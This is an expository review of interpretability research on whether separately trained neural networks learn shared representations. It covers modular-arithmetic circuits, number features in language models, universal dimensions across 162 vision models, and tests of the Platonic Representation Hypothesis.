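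Networks trained from different random seeds used different representations from the list, and different numbers of them, but some representations were more common than others. Across 50 networks trained on shuffles of five cards, the two most common were a one-dimensional representation, which records whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps, and a four-dimensional one. A six-dimensional representation never appeared. Networks trained on these shuffles therefore overlap more in the representations they use than networks trained on addition, where every frequency works equally well.

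Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for "weak universality", in which networks share principles, and against "strong universality", in which every network learns the same features. The results support an intermediate claim that networks draw their features from a common set.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with shuffles of five and six cards and found a different method. In their account, many neurons check where a single card ends up. Suppose the first shuffle moves card 5 to slot j, and the second moves whatever is in slot m to slot 1. The combined shuffle moves card 5 to slot 1 only if j = m. A neuron can test this by assigning the five slots the numbers −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, then subtracting slot m's number from slot j's. The result is 0 only if the slots are the same. ReLU turns negative results into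 0, so a second neuron with the signs reversed covers those cases. With five cards, 25 such tests identify the combined shuffle.

The two accounts are more similar than they seem. A table of which card goes to which slot is a matrix representation of the shuffle, and it consists of the common four-dimensional representation plus a constant part. Neurons that track single cards would therefore produce much of the evidence that Chughtai and colleagues took as a sign of matrix multiplication. Both groups experimented with removing or altering parts of the network, and they still disagreed about how it works. Stander and colleagues say it took extensive effort to understand why, and warn that confident interpretation is very hard even in a setting this simple.

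### Clocks, pizzas and doughnuts

Networks can also use the same circles in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. One had normal attention, which can multiply quantities that depend on the input, as the identities in step 2 require. In the other, they fixed the attention so that each number always had the same weight, so the attention layer could only add its inputs.

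Zhong and colleagues call the method that Nanda and colleagues found the Clock. The networks with fixed attention used another method, the Pizza, which starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\big),\ \sin\!\big(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\big)\Big).$$

On a twelve-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies in the direction of 8. These directions are opposite, but both sums equal 4 modulo 12. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, like slices of a pizza. The network can merge the slices using only absolute values, which ReLU units can compute because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

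The two methods give the candidate c slightly different scores:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \big|\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\big|\,\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor in the Pizza score is a weakness. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8, so both pairs have the centre as their midpoint even though their sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles. In one network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three circles gave 91.4%.

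The extra factor also distinguishes the two methods, because only the Pizza's score for the correct answer depends on the distance between a and b. In a network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores from one circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. When Zhong and colleagues trained networks with settings between fixed and normal attention, they found a clear switch from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks switched at settings closer to normal attention.

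Most of Zhong and colleagues' networks did not have clean circles. Among one-layer networks that reached 100% validation accuracy, only 34% passed a strict test for circularity, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity and cites seven studies, including Zhong and colleagues', but the counts in that study suggest that the circle depends heavily on the architecture and training settings.

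In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza use the same method. They took one network of each kind trained by Zhong and colleagues and examined the inputs to the ReLU for feed-forward neurons that shared a frequency. In both networks, these inputs formed the same flat disc, with more than 99% of the variance in two dimensions. They also conclude that the Clock as originally described does not occur naturally.

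The disc is strong evidence that the two networks share a representation at that layer, but weaker evidence that they share a whole algorithm. Zhong and colleagues had measured differences in the final scores, and later steps could use the same disc differently. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that when a network without attention received the two numbers side by side instead of added together, its neurons formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut) in four dimensions. A linear map can flatten the torus into the disc, but none can recover the torus from the disc, because adding the positions discards information.

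*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) looks for agreement at a more abstract level. It compares the networks' method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, but each frequency still narrows down the answer. In the example of 60 + 70, frequency 14 leaves 17 and the numbers a few steps of 8 away from it as candidates, and frequency 35 rules out most of the others.

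This account covers networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. It predicts that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough, and McCracken and colleagues found logarithmic growth in the trained networks. Because the account covers so many networks, it is less detailed about any one of them, and leaves out which frequencies a network uses and how its neurons combine them.

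### Numbers in language models

Language models learn circles for numbers too, and separately trained models tend to learn the same ones. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how models represent the numbers 0 to 999 before any layer has processed them. They treated the list of 1,000 representations as a signal and looked for repeating patterns. Patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers stood out in all the models from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3. They also stood out in language models that aren't transformers and in older methods that assign each word a fixed vector.

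These peaks are weaker evidence of shared features than they seem, because Fu and colleagues found the same peaks in a plain count of how often each number appears in the training text. To test for a usable feature, they checked whether a linear readout could recover a number's remainder, such as its remainder modulo 2 (whether it is odd or even) or modulo 10 (its last digit). They scored the readouts on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

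A transformer with 300 million parameters scored 96 on whether a number is odd or even and 85 on its last digit. An LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, was trained on the same text and scored about 0 on both, even though its peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

For example, suppose a network represents each number by a single value, with even numbers at 0, 100, 200 and so on, and odd numbers at 1, 101, 201 and so on. The values for odd numbers are on average 1 higher than those for even numbers, which is enough to produce a peak at period 2. But no cutoff separates odd from even, because the values within each group vary by much more than 1. Fu and colleagues prove that the peak is necessary for a linear readout to work but not sufficient.

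They then altered the training text to find out what the transformer needed to learn the last digit. The peaks remained in every case.

| Training text | Last-digit score |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45.0 |
| Text cut into windows of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between sequences | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced by a random draw with the same overall frequencies | about 0 |

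The network therefore learns usable features from the words and other numbers that appear around each number. The network's design also matters, because adding shortcuts that carry information past each layer allowed the LSTM to learn usable features.

In another experiment, Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the networks processed them in blocks of three digits, so they had to add each block modulo 1000. These networks all learned periods 2, 5 and 10, regardless of random seed or training algorithm. When each number fitted into a single block, the task no longer required modular addition, and the representations varied with both the seed and the algorithm. Networks that added in base 15 learned periods 3, 5 and 15 instead.

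Decimal notation thus makes some periods more useful than others, which the modulus 113 cannot do. The near-random choice of frequencies in the small networks probably comes from the symmetry of their task, and networks trained on ordinary data may agree on specific features much more often. Fu and colleagues found that remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 can be read out almost perfectly from language models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. The models may still use these remainders in different ways.

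### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that have identical outputs but very different internals. Each network draws one picture by taking every pixel's position and distance from the centre and returning a colour. Plotting a hidden neuron's activation at every pixel also gives a picture, so a researcher can see how the network builds up the final image.

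One of the networks draws a skull and comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from sets of random variations. This process evolved both the weights and the structure of the networks, without a target picture. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes, then compared it with a network trained by gradient descent, the standard method, to draw the same skull.

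The neurons of the evolved network mostly formed clean, reusable parts. Those of the trained network were disorganised, and Kumar and colleagues call this kind of disorganisation a *fractured entangled representation*. "Fractured" means the network handles one concept with several separate mechanisms, and "entangled" means mechanisms for unrelated concepts interfere with one another. They hypothesise that standard training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, including in large models.

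To test for fracture and entanglement, they changed a single weight gradually and redrew the picture at each step. As a toy example, suppose the brightness should be 5|x|, where x is the horizontal position and 0 is the middle. One network computes |x| in a single unit and multiplies it by 5. Another computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) in separate units, multiplies each by 5, and adds them. Both draw the same picture. If we raise one output weight from 5 to 8, the first network still draws a symmetric picture, with brightness 8|x|. The second network's picture becomes brighter on only one side, because no single part of the network represents the symmetry.

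Kumar and colleagues found that changing single weights was a far better way to vary meaningful properties of the picture in networks close to the clean ideal than in fractured ones. Comparing activations alone could miss this difference. In the toy example, adding the second network's two units gives |x| exactly, so a linear readout would find the symmetric feature in both networks. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues more generally that two representations can match in everything we observe and still respond differently when we intervene on them.

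The skull is a poor test of whether separately trained networks converge, because the two networks that draw it came from different search processes. Two networks trained by gradient descent might be fractured in similar ways. The trained network also had only one picture to reproduce, so it had little need for rules that work on new inputs, whereas the addition networks had to handle pairs that were not in their training data. Kumar and colleagues expect fracture wherever a search optimises for a single fixed objective. They do not claim that gradient descent always causes it, or that nothing else does. Their result does show that a correct output does not guarantee a well-organised representation.

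### From small networks to large ones

Addition modulo 113 is the clearest example of networks using a limited set of features, but in that case mathematics gives us the list of possible features. Nobody has a comparable list for photographs or text. Chughtai and colleagues still hope that a "periodic table" of features exists for real tasks, and the recurring periods in language models are a plausible early entry.

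A network's size alone doesn't determine how many of the available representations it learns, so larger networks won't necessarily learn them all and agree completely. McCracken and colleagues found networks that learn all the available frequencies, but these had one hidden layer and no trainable lookup table for the numbers. Adding either a lookup table or more layers cut the number of frequencies to a handful, which they could not explain. Chughtai and colleagues likewise found that transformers learned fewer representations than simpler networks, despite having more parameters.

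Kumar and colleagues reason about large models by analogy, treating the picture as a miniature of everything a language model could output. Their test doesn't carry over directly, because nobody can view all of a language model's outputs at once. A researcher could instead change one candidate feature in a large model and check whether related answers change together while unrelated answers stay the same. If a model uses separate mechanisms for arithmetic in physics and in calculus, as Kumar and colleagues suggest it might, changing one mechanism would leave arithmetic in the other subject unchanged.

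## What 162 vision models agree on about everyday objects

Nobody has a ready-made list of features for photographs, so researchers have to estimate one from the networks. In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) reduced each of 162 image models to 50 features and measured how consistently each feature recurred in the other models.

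The 162 models were 99 convolutional networks, 51 transformers and 12 networks of other designs. Some had learned to name the object in a photograph, some to match photographs with captions, and others to estimate depth or to recognise altered copies of the same picture. One was untrained and had random weights.

### From activations to 50 dimensions

The photographs came from THINGS, a database of 1,854 kinds of object. Mahner and colleagues used 12 photographs of each, or 22,248 in total, and recorded each model's activations in the layer just before the output. They then computed how similar the model made every pair of photographs. With z_i for the activations of photograph i, the similarity is

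$$S_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z_i - z_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant σ, chosen separately for each model, controls how fast it falls. As with CKA, rotating a model's activations leaves its table of similarities unchanged.

The next step is to explain that table with a small number of properties. An algorithm searches for a matrix W with one row per photograph, 50 columns and no negative entries, such that WWᵀ is as close as possible to S. Each column is a *dimension*, and its entries, called loadings, give the amount of that property in each photograph. Here is an invented example with four photographs and two dimensions:

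| Photograph | "Food" | "Yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| banana | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| lemon | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| broccoli | 0.9 | 0 |
| taxi | 0 | 0.6 |

The similarity of two photographs is the sum of the products of their loadings on each dimension. The banana and the lemon have a similarity of 0.56 + 0.30 = 0.86. The banana has a similarity of 0.72 with the broccoli and 0.30 with the taxi.

The ban on negative loadings singles out "food" and "yellow" here. Rotating the columns of W leaves WWᵀ unchanged, so without the ban, any two blends of food and yellow would explain the similarities equally well. With it, we can only swap the columns, because any other rotation would give either the broccoli or the taxi a negative loading. Real photographs don't determine the columns as precisely, and repeated runs on the same model produce somewhat different dimensions.

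Dimensions from different models assign loadings to the same photographs, which makes them directly comparable. The score for two dimensions u and v is the squared cosine of the angle between them,

$$s(u, v) = \frac{(u^\top v)^2}{\|u\|^2\,\|v\|^2}.$$

For each pair of models, the Hungarian algorithm then matches their 50 dimensions one to one.

Two dimensions without negative loadings always overlap a little, even when unrelated. To correct for this, Mahner and colleagues shuffled the photographs in one of the two models 1,000 times, repeated the matching each time, and noted the threshold *a* that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. They replaced the real score *s* with (*s* − *a*)/(1 − *a*), or with 0 if that was negative. For example, a raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.10 becomes 0.44. A dimension's *universality* is its average corrected score across the other 161 models.

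### Partial agreement

Universality ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. When Mahner and colleagues factorised the same model repeatedly from different random starts, the median agreement was 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimension reached only 64% of that ceiling. The ceiling leaves out the variation that retraining a model would add, which makes the differences between models look larger.

Agreement was nevertheless well above chance. The models' average universality was 0.196, compared with 0.030 for random noise and 0.031 for dimensions computed from the raw pixels. Eighty percent of the models had dimensions in both the top and the bottom quarter of the scores, so the low scores don't come from a few unusual models.

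A dimension can get a middling score because it has a close match in some models and none in others, because it has a loose match in all of them, or because it corresponds to two dimensions elsewhere. Suppose one model has an "animal" dimension that loads equally on 50 photographs of mammals and 50 of birds, while another has separate dimensions for mammals and birds. The animal dimension can pair with only one of these, for a squared cosine of 50²/(100 × 50) = 0.5, even though the two together add up to it exactly. A regression-based score, which can combine several dimensions, gave a similar ranking (a rank correlation of 0.82). The ranking is therefore fairly robust to the choice of score, but one-to-one matching may understate how much the models have in common.

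Mahner and colleagues gave random weights to all 79 distinct designs in their collection. The dimensions of these untrained networks rarely matched those of the trained models, with an average agreement of 0.047. But the untrained networks had an average agreement of 0.223 with each other, slightly more than the trained models had. Passing the same photographs through random filters is evidently enough to produce recurring dimensions. The amount of agreement between trained models is therefore weak evidence that they learned the same things. What their shared dimensions represent is stronger evidence.

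### The shared dimensions are the readable ones

To interpret the dimensions, Mahner and colleagues selected 1,059 representative ones and showed raters the 64 photographs with the highest loadings on each, using at most one photograph per kind of object. The raters decided whether the photographs shared a concept (semantic), a visual property such as colour or texture (visual), both, or neither.

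Raters labeled 78% of the least universal dimensions "neither" semantic nor visual, compared with only 4% of the most universal. They labeled 80% of the most universal dimensions "semantic" or "both", and the remaining 16% or so purely visual. For example, a dimension for prepared food had a universality of 0.30, and one for green plants had 0.29. A dimension for round, dial-like objects, which most raters called visual, had 0.15. One that grouped animals, tools, food and people had 0.01, and all ten of its raters chose "neither".

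The raters often disagreed, especially about dimensions that mixed concepts with appearance, but two checks without human raters gave the same pattern. The first compared the 12 photographs of each object. Their loadings should be similar on a dimension that represents a kind of object, but should vary on one that represents colour or viewpoint. Differences between kinds of object accounted for about 78% of the variance in loadings for the most universal tenth of dimensions, and about 29% for the least universal tenth. In the second check, more universal dimensions tended to have loadings that were easier to predict from the objects' names (a rank correlation of 0.62), but universality was unrelated to how well simple image statistics predicted the loadings.

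The choice of layer might explain this result, since many of the models use their last layers to separate kinds of object. Mahner and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis at three earlier depths. Average universality was highest near the input, at 0.377, much as the first-layer filters in Li and colleagues' AlexNets were the easiest to match. But early dimensions rarely represented concepts, and universality correlated less strongly with semantic content there (0.26, compared with 0.61 in the final layer tested). The models thus share concepts mainly in their late layers, although shared dimensions were easier to interpret at every depth.

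### The unshared dimensions matter just as much

The most important result for interpretability is that dimensions found in only one model contributed about as much to a model's similarity table as widely shared ones. Mahner and colleagues removed the dimensions one at a time and measured how much less of the table the remaining ones explained. The rank correlation between this loss and universality was 0.01 across all 8,100 dimensions, and the median correlation within individual models was 0.08.

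An interpreter who studies only the shared dimensions can misjudge which objects are most similar in a particular model. In the banana example, suppose "food" recurs across models and "yellow" does not. Using "food" alone, the banana's similarity is 0.72 with the broccoli and 0.56 with the lemon, but in the full model the lemon is closer. The error arises even though the label "food" is correct and may apply to many other models.

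The problem is worse in real models because people cannot interpret most of the missing dimensions. Looking for features that recur across models is a good way to find interpretable ones, as it was for neurons in GPT-2, but these features are no more important to a model's similarity structure than the rest.

However, a dimension could contribute to the similarity table by making two photographs more alike in the last layer, without changing the label the model gives either of them. Mahner and colleagues didn't remove dimensions from the running models, so their result doesn't show how much the unshared ones affect behaviour.

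Some of the unreadable dimensions could also be artifacts of the method. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot recover features stored in superposition or concepts that a model encodes at several levels of abstraction. Such features might show up as meaningless mixtures that differ between models, even if the models shared the underlying features.

### What explains universality, and what doesn't

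If a particular design or kind of training produced the shared dimensions, models with that property should have higher average universality. Mahner and colleagues compared groups of models that differed mainly in one respect:

| Factor | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 networks trained on the same ImageNet task | No significant effect |
| Amount of training data | 6 networks trained on ImageNet-1K, 6 on the larger ImageNet-21K | No significant effect |
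| Source of training data | 7 caption-matching models of one design | Scores varied less than among 7 random models |
| Method of learning without labels | 10 networks of one design | Contrastive methods higher, but not significantly |
| Use of captions | 9 transformers trained on the same photographs | Caption-only models lower, but not significantly |
| Number of parameters | All 162 models | Correlation of 0.08 |
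| Accuracy on ImageNet | 101 models | Rank correlation of −0.04 |

(Contrastive methods teach a network to represent altered copies of a picture similarly.)

There is only weak evidence that the training objective has no effect. Contrastive methods scored 1.76 standard deviations higher, a large difference that was not statistically significant, partly because there were only ten networks. The objective clearly mattered in another comparison, where networks of the same design were trained on the same photographs of indoor scenes but for different tasks. Average universality by type of task ranged from 0.05 for two-dimensional tasks, such as removing noise from a picture, to 0.12 for classifying objects or scenes.

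Narrow training data also seems to lower universality. Among four networks with the same design and objective, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056 and the one trained on ImageNet scored 0.106, although the face collection was more than twice as large. Many kinds of training probably lead to similar levels of universality if they are broad enough, and narrow training probably lowers it.

Universality also depends on which models are compared. At least 64 of the 162 were trained on the same ImageNet classification task, so some of the agreement on kinds of object might come from shared photographs and labels. Still, Mahner and colleagues found that the models' ranking barely changed when they used random samples of a fifth of the collection (a median rank correlation of 0.97).

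The lack of an effect of size or accuracy on universality does not necessarily contradict the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which predicts that models converge as they improve. The hypothesis concerns similarity among good models, while universality averages a model's similarity to all the others, including weak ones. A model could become more similar to the best models and less similar to the rest while its average stayed the same. Researchers also disagree about how much to trust the similarity scores used to support the hypothesis.

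### Monkeys and people

Universality was much better at predicting how closely a model resembled biological vision. Mahner and colleagues used brain recordings from two macaques that had seen the same 22,248 photographs. The recordings came from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that responds to objects. They predicted the activity at 298 recording sites from each model's 50 dimensions and tested the predictions on photographs left out of the fit. Models with higher average universality gave better predictions, with a correlation of 0.74 across models.

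Mahner and colleagues compared the models with people using about 4.6 million judgements in which someone saw three objects and picked the odd one out. A model's choice is the object left over after pairing the two most similar ones. The correlation between universality and agreement with people was 0.76. When they split each model's dimensions in half by universality, the more universal half matched the human choice 42% of the time and the less universal half 37%, where guessing would give 33%. All 50 dimensions together gave about 44%, so the more universal half accounts for most of a model's agreement with people.

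One possible explanation is that people, monkeys and shared dimensions all separate objects by category. After adjusting for how consistently each model's dimensions grouped photographs by category, the correlation with human judgements fell to 0.58, while the one with macaque activity stayed at 0.76. Universality among untrained networks also predicted agreement with human choices (0.67), but not macaque activity (0.06), so image statistics and network design may account for part of the human result.

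Training models to match human similarity judgements can make their representations more typical of models in general. Mahner and colleagues examined nine models that other researchers had given this extra training. Average universality rose from 0.203 to 0.258, with an increase in eight of the nine, and the models also became better at predicting macaque brain activity.

Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They split the activations of trained networks into principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, second most, and so on, and tested how well other networks could predict each component. Most components were specific to one network, but a small set recurred in networks with different random seeds, designs and tasks. Keeping only the most universal components, fewer than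 ten per network, barely reduced each network's similarity to brain scans of eight people.

The remaining components may still matter. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, points out that Chen and Bonner's measures mostly register directions with high variance and hardly detect the many low-variance dimensions a network can also have. He also notes that image models explain only about half of the variance in inferior temporal neurons, a figure that has barely changed in ten years. The shared dimensions are the most brain-like part of these models, but the models still don't capture a large part of what the brain represents.

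### Would other dimensions or photographs give the same answer?

Mahner and colleagues chose to use 50 dimensions. When they repeated the analysis with 10, 30 and 100, the ranking of models by universality hardly changed (rank correlations of at least 0.93), though it changed more with 200. This stability supports their comparisons between models, but it doesn't show that a model has 50 object features, because a factorisation into 50 dimensions returns 50 whether the model has 20 features or 2,000.

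In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) derived dimensions from odd-one-out choices, using a method that lets the data limit their number. They found 70 for the image network VGG-16 and 68 for people, so fifty is a reasonable but coarse level of detail for comparing models. The network's dimensions were more often visual, while the human ones were mostly semantic. VGG-16's 70 dimensions summarise a layer of 4,096 units and capture 84% of the variance in similarity between images. Features that vary little across the photographs hardly affect these similarities, so this kind of analysis can miss them even if the network relies on them.

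The ban on negative loadings also affects what the method can find. If a model encodes "natural or man-made" as one direction, with natural things at the positive end and man-made things at the negative end, the factorisation has to represent it with at least two dimensions. The ban is unlikely to be the reason that only some dimensions recur, since Chen and Bonner found the same broad pattern without it, and with photographs of everyday scenes. But it may well affect which dimensions appear to recur.

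*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a method that avoids both choices. It trains one shared dictionary for several models, so each entry has to help reconstruct the activations of all of them. The dictionary can have far more than 50 entries. But the method assumes the models share a set of concepts, so it is better suited to finding what they have in common than to measuring how much they differ.

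The photographs in THINGS mostly show a single object in the centre. Mahner and colleagues found a similar ranking of the models (a rank correlation of 0.81) with ObjectNet, whose photographs show objects in cluttered rooms and from unusual angles. Both collections consist of everyday objects, however. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), Ciernik and colleagues compared 64 image models on 23 collections, including textures and medical images. Which models resembled each other depended on the collection, especially for pairs with middling similarity. Similarities were most consistent across collections between models trained without labels or captions. A universality score from THINGS may therefore not reliably predict agreement on very different pictures.

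Agreement can also vary between individual photographs. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) introduces a method that aligns many models in a common space and scores each input separately, and identifies input properties that predict whether models agree. Mahner and colleagues recomputed universality within each kind of object, for example among the 12 photographs of dogs. The scores were almost the same as with shuffled photographs, and the researchers concluded that 12 were too few. It is therefore still unknown whether the models agree on what makes one dog look different from another.

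## Image models and text models: how much they agree, and how to measure it

Some of the agreement between image models comes from the pictures they are given, since even networks with random weights agreed when they processed the same pictures. A language model trained only on text never processes the pixels, so if it groups captions the same way an image model groups the pictures they describe, shared pixels cannot explain the agreement.

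In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues compared image and text models to support their conjecture that networks converge on one shared model of reality. They argue mainly that fewer solutions work well for larger models that must solve more tasks. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. In the hypothesis, photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the world that produces them corresponds to the real objects.

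### 1,024 pictures and their captions

Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and ran each picture through an image model and its caption through a language model. They found the picture's ten nearest neighbours in the image model and the caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model, then counted how many picture-caption pairs were on both lists, which is neighbour overlap with k = 10. Before measuring distances, they cut off extreme activations and scaled every representation to the same length. They did not know which layers should correspond, so they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

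The language models came from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA), and the image models were transformers trained in five different ways. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the image models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better image models also overlapped more with the language models. CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, overlapped more than the others, but their overlap fell after extra training to classify ImageNet photographs.

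The highest score was 0.16. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B and got 0.135, which means that the two models shared an average of 1.35 of their ten neighbours. Chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours, because each of the image model's ten neighbours has a 10 in 1,023 chance of being on the language model's list. The agreement is about 14 times the chance level, but on average more than eight of the ten neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and perfect agreement was mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

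"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also reports that, among 78 image models, those that did well on more of 19 varied tasks were more similar to one another. Many of the 78 were trained on artificial images, so the weak models may have differed partly because their training data did. Language models whose nearest neighbours overlapped more with those of DINOv2, an image model, did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. More detailed captions raised the overlap. In a small study of colours, both the words that occur together in text and the colours that occur together in photographs gave an arrangement similar to the one people perceive.

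From the start, the rising trend depended on which measure was used. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. They argued that CKA was too strict for their purpose because it also counts how similarly a model represents unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. When they used a hybrid of CKA and a nearest-neighbour measure, the trend became clearer as they reduced the number of neighbours. Later studies have mostly tried to explain this difference between measures.

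### More pictures to choose from

A collection of 1,024 pictures contains few close matches for any one picture. If it has only a handful of cars, both models will list the same cars as each car's neighbours, because nothing else is similar. In a collection of millions, an image model might pick cars photographed from the same angle, while a language model picks cars whose captions mention the same make. The two lists would then no longer overlap, even though both are sensible.

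Koepke and colleagues tested this by keeping the original 1,024 pairs as queries and adding more pairs in which the models could find neighbours. With 15 million pairs, the overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or 0.08 shared neighbours out of ten. At k = 1 it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. But when they set k to 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed about the same as the collection grew.

This is roughly what we would expect if the models agreed only on broad categories. Suppose two models sort everything into the same 100 equally large categories, but each orders the items within a category at random. With 1,000 items, each category has ten members, so an item's ten nearest neighbours are nearly the whole category and the overlap is close to 1. With 100,000 items, each category has 1,000 members, and two random sets of ten share 0.1 items on average, an overlap of 0.01. If k is instead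 1% of the collection, which is 1,000 neighbours here, both lists cover nearly the whole category and the overlap stays close to 1.

The real models agree on somewhat more than this. In the example, enlarging the collection from 1,024 to 15 million would divide the overlap by about 15,000, but the measured overlap fell only by a factor of 17 and was still about 12,000 times chance. Koepke and colleagues put this ratio at about 800, but the larger number follows from their own figures. However, they found that most of the nearest-neighbour matches remaining in the large collections were near-duplicates they had failed to remove, such as two crops of the same picture. They also argue that a high multiple of chance is the wrong standard for convergence, since identical representations would give the same neighbours at every level of detail.

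In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi and colleagues argue that the overlap falls because an item's tenth nearest neighbour is closer in a larger collection. Suppose two models' distances typically differ by 1 unit. If the tenth neighbour is 20 units away, most of the ten neighbours are close enough to appear on both models' lists. If it is only 1 unit away, almost any of them could drop off one list. The overlap can therefore fall sharply without any change in either model. On captioned photographs from another collection, COCO, they found that the median overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.091 with 256 items to 0.0085 with 16,384. Scores for k = 10 and k = 100 differed by at most 4% when each k was the same share of its collection.

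They conclude that the collapse is at least partly due to this change of scale. Koepke and colleagues also say that overlap at a fixed k becomes a more fine-grained measure as the number of items grows, so the two groups agree on the mechanism. An overlap score therefore means little unless we know both k and the number of items.

The change of scale doesn't explain why some pairs of models lose so much more than others. Shi and colleagues' fitted slopes give these changes each time the number of items doubles:

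| Models compared | Change in overlap at k = 10 |
|---|---|
| Two training runs of the language model Pythia-410M | −1% |
| Two different image models | −14% |
| An image model and a language model | −33% |
| Chance | −50% |

Koepke and colleagues found a similar contrast when they increased the number of items from 1,024 to a million. The overlap at k = 1 fell by a factor of about 50 between an image model and a language model, but by at most a factor of 2 between two models of the same kind. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA kept an overlap of about 0.6. Models of the same kind therefore still agree on fine distinctions where image and language models do not.

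Models of the same kind have an advantage because they receive identical inputs, while a caption leaves out much of what a picture shows. To reduce this advantage, Koepke and colleagues had a Gemini model write captions of about 500 words for the million pictures. These captions raised the overlap, but it still fell as the collection grew. They found similar results with other image and language models, when they reselected the best layers for each collection size, and in smaller experiments with video and sound.

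Many captions can fit one picture, and vice versa, so a low overlap can mean that the collection has more of one than the other, rather than that the models disagree. When Koepke and colleagues added up to 11 captions per picture, or 12 generated pictures per caption, the overlap fell, even though they counted any caption of the right picture as a match.

### Do better language models still agree more?

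The main evidence for convergence was that agreement with image models rose as language models improved, rather than the level of agreement. Koepke and colleagues found that this trend disappeared with a million items and k = 10, but returned when k was 1% of the items. So better language models agree more with image models about broad groupings, but there is no sign that they agree more about fine distinctions.

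Koepke and colleagues also extended the original experiment to 55 language models, including newer ones. They fitted a line to the older models' results and checked whether it predicted the overlap for models that outperformed all those in the original study. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the overlap levelled off, and the line predicted it less accurately than the newer models' average did. On two tests closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued, and the line explained 30% and 49% of the variation in overlap.

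The image models could still be the reason the overlap levelled off. Koepke and colleagues saw it level off with all four sizes of DINOv2 they used, but they did not test whether it would keep rising if the image and text models improved together.

### Broad groups and fine distinctions

To find out where image and language models disagree, Koepke and colleagues generated captions for ImageNet photographs, which come with category labels. One of their measures, representational similarity analysis (RSA), ranks all pairs of pictures by distance in each model and correlates the two rankings. They compared the scores with those between two image models, since even good models of the same kind don't agree perfectly.

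An image model and a language model reached 83–92% of the agreement between two image models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% by RSA. CKA mostly reflects the directions along which a representation varies most, while RSA gives every pair of pictures equal weight. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three directions with the most variance in each model, the RSA score between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 when they restored the other directions. Restoring them lowered the score between two models of the same kind by at most 0.02, so the lower-variance directions carry real information that models of the same kind share but that image and language models arrange differently.

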